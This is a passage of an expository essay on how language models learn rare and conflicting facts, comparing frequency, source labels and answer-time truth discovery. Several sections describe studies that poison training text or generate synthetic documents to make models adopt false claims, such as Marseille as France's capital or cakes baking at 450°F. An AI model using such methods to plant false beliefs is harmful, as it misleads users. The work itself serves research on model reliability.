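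Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose only linearly with the logarithm of model size. By extending that line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times its actual size, to match people or a strong specialised system. They give 10¹⁵ in their introduction, and the figure varies with the model and the test. Combining corpora also looked unpromising, because five separately collected corpora covered much the same facts, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their document counts. Retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs helped much more, especially with rare facts.

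Mallen and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time with PopQA (2022), a dataset of 14,267 questions. They used an entity's popularity on Wikipedia as a stand-in for its frequency in training text, which is easier than linking entities across a whole corpus. Many later studies do the same.

### Rare facts in current models

Models have since become much better at rare facts without growing to anything like 10¹⁸ parameters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate two reasons for a wrong answer. The fact may be missing from the model's weights, or the model may have stored it but fail to recall it. They tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model can usually answer four differently worded questions about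 it. Two of the four questions give the answer and ask for the subject.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly, or 11–12% when they could generate intermediate reasoning ("thinking") before answering. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where frequency still matters:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-visited fifth of pages | Most-visited fifth of pages |
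|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

So rare facts are nearly always in the weights, but they are harder to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues note that this may not hold outside Wikipedia, whose facts are relatively prominent. Developers often train on Wikipedia several times over, so a model may see even a rarely visited page repeatedly. Facts about the Tarnholt footbridge would be much rarer in the training data.

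The effect of popularity also differs between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorts entities into three bands by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. It reports precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct, and recall, the share of the available facts that the model gives. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 in the least popular band to 0.47 in the most popular, but its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Both measures rose for DeepSeek V3.2, while Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed below 0.10 in every band. GPT-5.4 may already be doing what the frequency view recommends, by giving fewer facts about obscure subjects and keeping to those it has higher confidence in.

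Less is known about how facts enter the weights. The models in *LMEnt*, which were built to study this, recall more facts as they train on more text. The 600-million-parameter model, trained only on Wikipedia, beat checkpoints of two models with a billion parameters trained on a mixture of web pages, mathematics and code. The test covered Wikipedia facts, which favoured the smaller model, but the result suggests that recall depends on the kind of text as well as the amount.

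### Facts seen once

In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved the first version of a theorem that explains why some errors remain even if the training text is perfect. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to "I don't know" answers. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Birthdays are the usual example, since nothing about a person's name or career reveals the date.

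Suppose the training text contains 100 statements of people's birthdays. Eighty are about people such as Einstein, who each appear several times, and 20 are about people who appear only once. The singleton rate is the number of people who appear exactly once divided by the number of statements, here 0.20. It also estimates how often the model will encounter a person it has never seen. This is because, if we shuffle the statements, the last one has a 20 in 100 chance of being about somebody who does not appear in the other 99. Alan Turing used this idea to estimate the probability of outcomes missing from a sample.

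If users ask about people roughly as often as the text mentions them, about a fifth of their questions will therefore concern birthdays that the model has never seen. A base model, fresh from training on raw text, will usually give a date, because that is what the text does. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so nearly all these answers will be wrong. With probability of at least 99%, the theorem gives

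error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements and δ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and 100 million statements, the second and third terms are only 0.005 and 0.015, so a well-calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 statements the third term is 0.90 and the bound is useless.

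The singletons only indicate how many other birthdays the training text has left out, so the bound would still hold even if a model memorised every birthday that appeared once. The theorem assumes that the questions resemble the training text, that each fact has one correct answer and one way of stating it, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these conditions fail.

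The singleton rate does not depend on where a claim comes from. A birthday from a family's obituary and one invented on a forum would each count once, although the assumption of error-free text excludes the invented one. The theorem also doesn't help detect an error repeated on forty pages, because those pages add no singletons and make the text look better covered than it is.

A model can escape the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues show that a system which answers from a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. They want benchmarks to stop penalising this behaviour. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. An answer that is right with probability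 p then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The deduction is 9 points at a threshold of 90% and 3 points at 75% (the paper mistakenly gives 2).

Results on one benchmark that penalises wrong answers suggest that models can learn to do this. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, were 64% and 81% respectively. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions and withheld a full answer on about 12%. A year later, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. If the rate is still defined the same way,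 the model was wrong on at most about 2% of questions.

This strongly supports the claim that a model can detect gaps in its knowledge without tracing any sources, but it doesn't settle what happens with a widely copied error. A model declines to answer when training has left its confidence low, and forty pages giving the same wrong year would tend to make its confidence high.

### When the training text repeats a falsehood

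The main objection to the frequency view is that the loss function rewards a model for predicting every copy. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) warn in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* that a model trained on text with several answers to one question may choose more or less at random between answers of similar frequency, or give the most frequent one.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how repetition affects facts a model has already learned. They took 52 questions with simple answers, such as what the capital of France is, and paired each correct answer with a plausible false one, such as Marseille. They wrote both versions in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic papers. They then continued training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mixtures of the true and false text.

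| False share of the added text | Responses giving the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

According to the paper's abstract, "moderate" poisoning of 50–100% caused flips of over 55%, but at 50% the figure was about half that. Earlier training evidently still influenced the models' answers, since a model that only matched the new text would have given the false answer half the time when half the text was false. Answers that changed mostly went from true to false, and the share of unclear responses stayed at roughly 25–35%. The change was often sudden, and with fully false text it was visible after about 1,000 training steps. Some models also produced justifications for the new answer, such as that helium has four protons.

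The experiment's conditions were harsh because the models were small and the added text contained only the tested facts, whereas real training would surround a falsehood with a great deal of other material. Some of the false text was also not clearly false. For a question about what rubber object hockey players hit, the right answer was "puck" and the wrong one was "ball", but several of the passages about balls describe street hockey, where players do use a ball. Still, the false passages resemble the copies that worry historians most, because each set repeats in different words one invented claim that no witness reported. Churina and colleagues did not compare these passages with the same number of independent reports, so their results can't show whether models discount copies at all.

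When two versions of a fact are equally common, a model's uncertainty may reflect the disagreement. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on biographies of invented people. A thousand people had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the university they attended, and another thousand had only one. The researchers examined the models' provisional predictions at successive layers, the stages through which a model processes its input. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell steadily until about layer 40. After that, it rose in the model trained on both versions but kept falling in a comparison model trained without the contradictions. The other three models behaved similarly. This favours the frequency view, because the uncertainty appears without any information about sources. But a conflict between forty pages and three documents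 would be much less even, and might leave the model with little uncertainty.

For facts in natural web text, models often leave out the less common version. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions about little-mentioned facts for which reputable sources give two different answers. Some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August, probably because she was baptised on the 27th. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and neither to about 2%. On nearly all the rest, it gave only one.

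Pan and colleagues then counted the documents supporting each version in an open web corpus, since most developers don't disclose their own training text. Models were more likely to recall only one answer when more documents supported the more common version. An increase of one standard deviation in documents for the rarer version was associated with a 15-point rise in the share of questions on which models gave both. These are correlations, and the counts include copies. They are consistent with models leaving out a minority account because too few pages repeat it, however good those pages are.

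Models pick up on some features of text besides frequency. Pham and colleagues describe earlier work by Li and colleagues (2024), who found that when training texts conflict, models favour formal, well-written ones with fewer spelling mistakes. That preference may help against careless forum posts, but it would help less with the schoolteacher's letter and the railway inspector's logbook, because models could easily favour a polished tourism site over either of them.

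### Removing the copies

Defenders of frequency can reply that duplicates should be removed before counting. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2021) reports a 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Models trained on the deduplicated data reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often, and reached the same or better accuracy in fewer steps. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generate a passage that appears ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appears once. Exact copies can therefore have a disproportionate influence, at least on what a model repeats word for word.

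Deduplication would work well on the simplest version of the Tarnholt example. If all forty pages are exact copies, one remains alongside the three eyewitness documents, and matching frequencies gives 1911 a probability of 25% instead of 93%. But if ten of the forty had reworded the sentence enough to escape detection, eleven pages for 1911 would remain, and the probability would be 79%. The result depends on how people happened to copy the sentence, and language models now make rewording very easy.

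Removing duplicates can also destroy good evidence. Two clerks who separately record the same death may use identical stock phrases, and a program that compares wording would treat one entry as a copy. If people prefer to repeat true claims, the number of copies is also evidence, and deduplication discards it. A developer who trusts frequency for that reason can't consistently remove the copies first.

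Developers don't train on the web's own frequencies. They use quality filters to discard many pages. Pan and colleagues looked for their questions in pages that one common filter would reject, because those pages contain rare facts that the filter would remove. Developers also often include text from sources they trust, such as Wikipedia, several times. The frequencies a model learns from therefore already reflect judgements about sources, but developers judge whole sites or types of page, a practice that Langlois and Seignobos warned against.

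## The case for training on text that names its source

The model never sees a developer's judgements about sources. It receives the forty pages about the Tarnholt footbridge and the three eyewitness documents as 43 unsigned passages, and it cannot weigh information it was never shown. If each passage came with its web address or archive reference, the model could learn what each source tends to print and how often that agrees with the rest of the training text.

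Naming the source in training text could help a model predict text better, tell users where a fact came from, or learn more from sources with a good record. Historians would recognise only the last as weighing a source, and it is the hardest to demonstrate.

### Putting the address in front of the text

Metadata conditioning means training a model on documents preceded by a label, such as their web address. In an early example, *CTRL* (2019), Keskar, McCann and colleagues trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text marked with control codes. They took the codes from structure that already came with the text. According to *BOLD* (2021), a dataset for measuring bias in generated text, one code stood for English Wikipedia, and the codes "Opinion" and "Thought" each stood for a forum on Reddit. A user could choose a code to get text in the style of that source.

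The codes also work in reverse. The model assigns a probability to a passage under each code, so Bayes's theorem gives the probability of each code for a given passage:

P(code | passage) ∝ P(passage | code) × P(code).

Keskar and colleagues proposed using a model trained on text that names its source to find which part of the training data a passage most probably belongs to. But this only identifies the kind of source likely to contain such a passage, and the model may have learned the facts in it from somewhere else.

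Gao and colleagues adapted the idea so that the finished model works with or without a label. For the first 90% of training, each document starts with the domain name of its website, followed by a blank line. The loss covers only the document, so the model learns to use the domain name but not to predict it. Training minimises the average of −log p(x | c), where x is the document and c is the domain name, instead of −log p(x). For the last 10% of training, the documents have no labels. This final stage is necessary because a model trained only on labelled text does badly without a label. On one set of hard science questions, it scored 28.8%, against 42.7% for an ordinary model.

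Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of text labeled with its source. It averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to catch up, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third with almost no extra computation. Gao and colleagues found gains with models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with three corpora, though they had the resources to run each experiment only once.

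The individual scores don't suggest that the model became a better judge of facts. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, its score rose from 36.1% to 36.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary models reached 37.8% with either stricter filtering or more text. Gao and colleagues also replaced the addresses with hashes, which are meaningless strings, and with topics generated by a language model. Both kinds of label worked, and they concluded that labels mainly group related documents. A topic label doesn't identify who wrote a page, so a model can get this benefit without learning anything about reliability.

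A second experiment is more encouraging. A model trained with web addresses answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the address of the trivia site Fact Monster came before them, compared with 53.6% for the address of the message board 4chan and 54.7% for no address. Invented addresses also helped if they sounded suitable, such as one containing "factquizmaster". In a similar test, addresses made almost no difference to a model trained without them. So the model trained with addresses had learned that some kinds of site give more correct answers than others, but it used this information only when the prompt included an address.

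The same would happen with the footbridge. A model trained with addresses could learn that the tourism site gives 1911 and the county archive gives 1912. If the prompt started with the archive's address, it would answer 1912. But users ask questions without an address, and then the best prediction is an average over all the sources the text might come from, which gives 1911 a probability of 40/43, or 93%, as before. Conditioning on the source separates the two versions without favouring either. Labels can improve the answer to an unlabelled question only if they change how much the model learns from each source during training.

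### Right answers in different places

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos labelled training text with its source to help models choose between conflicting answers. "When does the school year start?" has different answers in the United States and Australia, and models tend to give the American one everywhere. The researchers trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news in which each article started with its web address, country and continent, and trained matching models on the same articles without these labels. They then asked the models 1,700 questions, each with different correct answers in two countries, and named the country in the prompt. A model passed if its scores shifted towards the locally correct answer for both countries.

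| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Labels in training helped models of both sizes, but the larger model gained much more from its size than from the labels, and it still failed on three-quarters of the questions. The address alone provided most of the improvement in predicting text. Adding the country changed little, probably because many addresses already reveal it. Leaving out all the articles from one continent made the model worse at predicting that continent's news, even with labels.

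Both answers in this test are correct in their own country, but the two dates for the footbridge cannot both be correct. Knowing which site gives which date doesn't show which date is right. A model could match answers to places very well and still be unable to judge which of two newspapers to believe.

An address is also only a small part of a document's provenance. A page that the tourism site copied from the blog carries the tourism site's address, which doesn't identify the blogger. Tracing the copy would require another label for the original source, and web pages seldom provide that information. A publication date would be easier to add. *MAPLE* suggests using dates to separate answers that were correct at different times, and they might also help a model learn that a page from 2009 was written long after a flood in 1911.

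### Teaching a model to name its source

A model trained with addresses in front of the text can use them but has had no practice producing them. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model to cite the training document behind an answer. They made 100,000 documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people. Each document had an identifier made from parts of the surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for a document about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston.

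They trained an existing model on these documents with the identifiers included. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they counted the identifier in the loss, because the model had to learn to write it. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about some of the documents, where each answer ended with the right identifier. Finally, they asked about the other documents, whose facts and identifiers the model had seen only in the first stage.

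When the identifier came only at the end of each document, the model failed to cite documents outside the fine-tuning set, perhaps because it had learned to write the identifier after reading a whole document but not after recalling one fact. Khalifa and colleagues tried either repeating the identifier after every sentence or having the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. Including several copies of each document with the sentences shuffled also helped. They report that with these changes the model cited the remaining documents reasonably well, with little harm to its ability to predict text.

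Each fact in this collection appears in exactly one document, so the model never has to decide whether to cite an original or one of its copies. The model can also guess part of the identifier from the question, since a question about Lora Johnston suggests an identifier containing "joh". Khalifa and colleagues chose these identifiers as a compromise between ones that are too easy to guess and ones unrelated to the text.

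*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels whole datasets instead of documents. Each training example appears in two forms. The first is an ordinary question and answer, and the second adds a trigger before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses on the two forms, so users get ordinary answers, while a developer who adds the trigger also gets the tag.

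Researchers tested two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, with subjects ranging from invented authors to medical questions. The models named the correct dataset for about 96% of new questions. But a separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, trained to guess the dataset from the answer, scored about 98%. The datasets cover such different subjects that a model could name the right one without any record of where it learned the fact.

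A further test supports this suspicion. Mo and colleagues asked questions that combined facts from two tagged sources, sampled ten responses to each, and counted a success if both correct tags appeared among them. The success rates were 99.6% and 99.8%, yet the models answered only 30% and 21% of the questions correctly. So they usually named the right sources even when their answer was wrong, probably because the question's subject was enough to identify the sources. The subject would not be enough to identify the source of a claim about the footbridge, since the tourism site and the railway inspector both wrote about it. A better test would use several datasets that give different answers to the same questions.

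The tags also give developers a crude way to make a model disregard a discredited source. If a developer puts a dataset's tag in the prompt, the model refuses almost every question that draws on that dataset and answers nearly all the others. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources, and that someone could fine-tune a model to give false tags.

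The alternative is to train normally and trace the sources afterwards. In their survey *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain that markers added before training give explicit answers but require control of the training process, while methods applied afterwards work on existing models but give only probable answers. Those answers can be poor. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and tried to find the article behind each response. Their best method put a correct document among its top ten candidates 52.2% of the time, against 37.3% for the best ordinary search method. They deliberately made the task hard by disguising many of the questions and including documents that closely resembled the right article but lacked the crucial fact. Real web text is full of such near-matches, so these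 results favour keeping the source attached from the start.

But naming a source does not by itself change a model's confidence. A model that cited the 2009 blog post for the date of the flood might still assign that date a 93% probability.

### Learning which sources to believe

There is reason to expect ordinary training to teach a model which sources to trust. The contents of a Wikipedia article help predict many other documents, while those of a 4chan post help predict few, so a model that absorbs more from Wikipedia should predict text better overall. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models learn to do this.

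The experiment used facts about 4,000 famous people, with each name replaced by a random alias. A question might read "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". Separate training examples defined the aliases. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is a tag standing for the source, and the rest means that xyz is Cleopatra. The two tags were random strings, so neither had any meaning for the model beforehand.

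In the first stage, they fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and questions together. Definitions tagged reliable always agreed with the answers, and those tagged unreliable never did. For example, the model might read in an unreliable definition that the alias abc refers to Socrates, and in an answer that abc lived in the United Kingdom. After this stage, the model answered new questions about an alias better if it had seen a reliable definition than if it had seen none. An unreliable definition made its answers slightly worse.

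The second stage used only definitions, with new people and new aliases, and this time the definitions were correct under both tags. Because the training text contained no questions, treating the tags differently could not improve the model's predictions. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model still did better on those defined with the reliable tag. The gap was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, each with new random strings, and it was wider when they asked directly for the person's name. The model had learned to predict the definitions under both tags equally well, so it had memorised both sets but made more use of the set with the reliable tag.

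Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second without being designed to. The effect became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. They also found it in three other families of language model, with questions about films and books, and in a small image-recognition network.

One of their variations, in which the tags were only partly reliable, gave mixed results. When each tag was right half the time, the model correctly ignored them. When the better tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it too much. It absorbed that tag's false definitions more than the other tag's true ones, even though it had also trained on questions that showed which definitions were false. Langlois and Seignobos objected to sorting authors into trustworthy and suspect because it leads to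 this kind of overreliance.

A third tag first appeared in the second stage. Strangely, when the researchers asked directly for the names, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag, as expected. The two-stage result suggests that the model had learned to discount a bad source, but it doesn't show that it trusted a source with a good record more than one with no record. Trusting both equally would be a problem on the web, where a new content farm has no record.

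The researchers looked for a mechanism in the gradients, the directions in which each training example pushes the weights. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag pushed the weights in much the same direction as learning the correct answers about that person. The two directions matched less well for the unreliable tag. Training with small batches, where each update uses only a few examples, may encourage such agreement. The effect weakened as the batches grew and effectively disappeared when each update used the whole dataset, but the model's general performance also fell. The implications for pretraining are unclear, because its batches contain millions of tokens but are tiny compared with the corpus.

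The researchers also tried to read the tag from the model's internal activity as it answered a question about an alias, but they failed when definitions followed the usual order of tag, alias and name. So the model was probably not recalling that a definition came from a bad source and then rejecting it. The tag had affected what the model learned but left no trace they could detect. A model like this might give a well-founded answer but be unable to say which source it had discounted, so trusting good sources and citing them may need separate training.

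The most serious limitation for historians is that a "reliable" source in these experiments is one that agrees with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could therefore make a bad source look good. In the Tarnholt example, the tourism site agrees with 39 other pages, and the schoolteacher's letter agrees with only two documents. A model that learned reliability from agreement would trust the tourism site more, repeating the mistake of counting copies for whole sites instead of single claims. The method needs independent confirmation in the training text, or a way to remove the copies before checking which sources agree.

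A document can count as useful for reasons unrelated to its truth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe work by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who put a fixed string before "useful" documents and found that models then answered questions about those documents better. In that work, usefulness depended on how often documents about the same subject appeared.

### Two news sources that disagree

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested a more direct conflict between sources. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions that named no source and matched one of the two outlets. They defined TechNews's reliability as the share of these unsourced descriptions that matched its own. They fine-tuned the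 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all this text, then asked it about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the two conflicting reports.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model learned to prefer the outlet with the better record, and it applied this preference to claims about chatbots, a topic on which nobody had checked either outlet. The questions didn't mention the outlets, so the labels in training improved answers to unlabelled questions, as the provenance view requires.

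These results show which answer the model gave, not how confident it was. If TechNews is right three times out of four when the two outlets disagree, a good forecaster would choose its version every time, but with only 75% confidence. It is therefore sensible for the model to agree with TechNews 92% of the time, but a model that was also 92% confident would be overconfident. The test also measured only recall. When the researchers tried to get the model to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet described, the early results were inconclusive.

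Two outlets and 60 invented products are also far from the conditions of the web, where a model would see text from millions of sites and could check most of them on only a handful of claims. A small site might only ever publish two checkable facts, and getting both right would be weak evidence that its next claim is correct.

### A record of being right and an air of authority

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found what seems to be evidence for the opposite. They tested how deeply a language model can come to believe a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents in which it was true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The model then usually used the false claim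 in practical tasks and defended it when challenged, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

To test whether credibility mattered, Slocum and colleagues had the language model Claude rewrite the documents in four ways. One version attributed the material to well-known, credible people and institutions, another attributed it to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other signs of authority. Models trained on any of these three versions absorbed the false claim equally well. The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, which lowered some scores, especially on a test that itself used highly technical text. But the rewriting had also made the documents more generic, so the researchers could not tell which change had lowered the scores. In another experiment, they found that the documents worked best when they stated the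 claim clearly and didn't contradict one another, and that realism mattered much less.

The two kinds of experiment manipulated different things. The random tags used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues carried no authority, and all their influence came from a record of agreeing or disagreeing with the answers. The synthetic documents cited famous institutions, but the fine-tuning text never showed whether those institutions were right. A model can learn to use a source's record and still ignore an institution's name, which a forger could copy.

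This doesn't fully resolve the conflict. Real institutions have a record, and Llama's original training must have included a great deal of text by and about well-known ones. If that training had taught it to learn more from them, the version with real names should have worked better than the one with invented names. It didn't, which is some evidence that ordinary pretraining does not build this kind of trust. Supporters of provenance can reply that ordinary pretraining removes the addresses, so the model had little chance to connect an institution with the accuracy of what it publishes.

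A small advantage for credible sources might also have been impossible to see with 40,000 documents all supporting the same claim. Slocum and colleagues found that 10,000 documents were enough for models to adopt the more plausible claims, as measured by simple tests. The advantage would be more likely to show up with 500 documents, or if half the documents contradicted the other half.

They also had no version that attributed the claim to a source known to be unreliable, such as a satirical newspaper. This omission matters because of the puzzling result with the unseen tag. If models mainly learn to discount bad sources, replacing an unknown expert with a famous one would probably make little difference, and both findings could be correct.

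### A test during pretraining

To settle the question, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text in which sources' track records and appearances vary independently. They could add a few hundred invented websites to an ordinary corpus. Some would have a good record, with independent documents elsewhere in the corpus confirming most of what they said. Others would have a bad record, with such documents contradicting them, and the rest would have no record. Half the sites in each group would have official-sounding names and professional prose, and the other half would look amateurish. Each site would also make some claims that appeared nowhere else.

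The researchers would then train three models on this corpus, one with the correct addresses, one with none and one with the addresses shuffled among the documents. The third model would show whether any benefit came from the sources' records or just from having labels. All three would finish training on unlabelled text, as in Gao and colleagues' method, and the test questions would not mention a source.

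If models can learn whom to believe, the first model should give a higher probability to new claims from sites with a good record, even if those sites look amateurish. If models judge by appearance, all three should prefer the polished sites. If the first model predicts text better but treats the new claims alike, the labels reduce the data needed for training but don't teach the model to judge sources. The number of documents behind each claim should range from one to several thousand, so that repetition doesn't hide the effect.

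In a harder version, the sites with bad records would copy one another. Researchers could build it by adding addresses to mixtures of true and false text like those of Churina and colleagues. A model that learned reliability from agreement alone would start to trust the copying sites as the copies multiplied. A model that followed the historians' rules would not, but it would first have to recognise the copying, and an address alone might not reveal it.

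Training would take a moderate amount of computing. In *MAPLE*, a model with a billion parameters took about five days to train on a single machine with four graphics processors, so a dozen such models would take about two months on the same machine. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first noticed implicit meta-learning at a billion parameters, so models of 3 billion or more would give a fairer test. *MAPLE* has much of the right design, including matching models trained with and without addresses, but its competing answers are all correct somewhere.

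Other work puts information about sources in the prompt. This tests how a model uses a source's track record, but not whether it can learn one during training. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), for example, the prompt supplies the track records of fictional informants, and the experiments measure how far models extend trust based on those records to different kinds of claim. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models respond more to a source's popularity than to its reliability. This is roughly what one would expect from training on unlabelled text, where popular sources appear constantly but nothing systematically records how often they were right.

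## The case for weighing sources at the time of answering

A model's judgement about a source is hard to inspect or change if it exists only in the model's weights. If the Tarnholt blogger admitted to guessing the year, a developer would have to train the model further to account for this. When an assistant searches the web before answering, a separate program can grade the retrieved pages, record its reasons and revise a grade the same day.

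### Discounting the copies

The idea is older than language models. In the 2000s, database researchers wanted to combine data from websites that disagreed about simple facts, a problem they called truth discovery. In the usual method, a program first assumes that all sources are equally accurate and picks the most probable answer to each question. It then re-estimates each source's accuracy from the answers it picked, and repeats both steps with the new estimates until they stop changing.

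Copying can ruin this loop, because a site that many others copy wins the votes and then looks accurate. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs that spread from source to source. To address copying, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, added copy detection to the loop. In their example, five sites list the employers of five database researchers. Site A is right about everyone, and sites D and E copied site C with a few changes.

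| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

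A plain vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because C, D and E outvote the others each time.

The program finds copiers by comparing every pair of sites, using the shared-error rule that editors apply to manuscripts. Suppose that independent entries are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier takes 80% of its entries from another site. Two independent sites then give the same right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a site and its copier do so with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.77, so a shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2. Independent sites give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2/10 = 0.004, compared with 0.16 for a site and its copier. A shared wrong answer therefore multiplies the odds by 40, while a disagreement divides them by 5.

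Sites A and B share three right answers and disagree twice, which multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2³ × 0.2², or about 0.07. Sites C and D share two right answers and three wrong ones, which multiplies the odds by more than 90,000. The program then counts each copier only for the entries it probably supplied itself. Among C, D and E, the first site gets one vote, the second 0.2 and the third 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 1.24. A and B together have almost two votes, which is enough to correct the entries for DeWitt and Halevy.

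The answer for Carey's employer is still wrong, because 1.24 votes for BEA beat one each for UC Irvine and AT&T. But site A has now been right more often than the others, so its vote should count for more. Dong and colleagues give a site with accuracy a the weight ln[na/(1 − a)], where n is the number of possible wrong answers. These weights add up like the log-odds from independent witnesses. With these weights, UC Irvine wins in the fourth round and all five answers are right.

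Comparing sites requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is what the program is meant to determine, so it starts with a guess and revises it. In the first round, it put the chance of copying between A and B at 87%, because it had not yet identified their shared answers as correct. After it had picked its answers, the figure fell to 18%. Copy detection has to start in the first round. Otherwise, a much-copied site wins the early votes, and the program then treats the errors that site shares with its copiers as correct answers.

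Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookshops that listed who wrote 1,263 computing books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A plain vote among the shops was right for 71%. Weighting the shops by accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. The shops that appeared to be copied most were not especially accurate, and a vote among the top ten of them was right only 58% of the time. In simulations where four-fifths of the sites were copiers, weighting by accuracy without looking for copies did worse than a plain vote.

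To tell that the genealogy forum had copied the tourism site, a program would have to compare what the two sites publish about other villages and look for the same mistakes, because the date of the Tarnholt flood alone would not be enough. This is easy with bookshops, which all answer the same question in nearly the same format. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues concluded in *VERA* that no single truth-discovery method suits every case when online information is more varied.

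### Scoring the whole web

Google researchers attempted it anyway. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) started from 2.8 billion simple statements that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion pages. Each statement has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The researchers used the usual loop to estimate each site's trust score, which is the probability that a statement on the site is correct.

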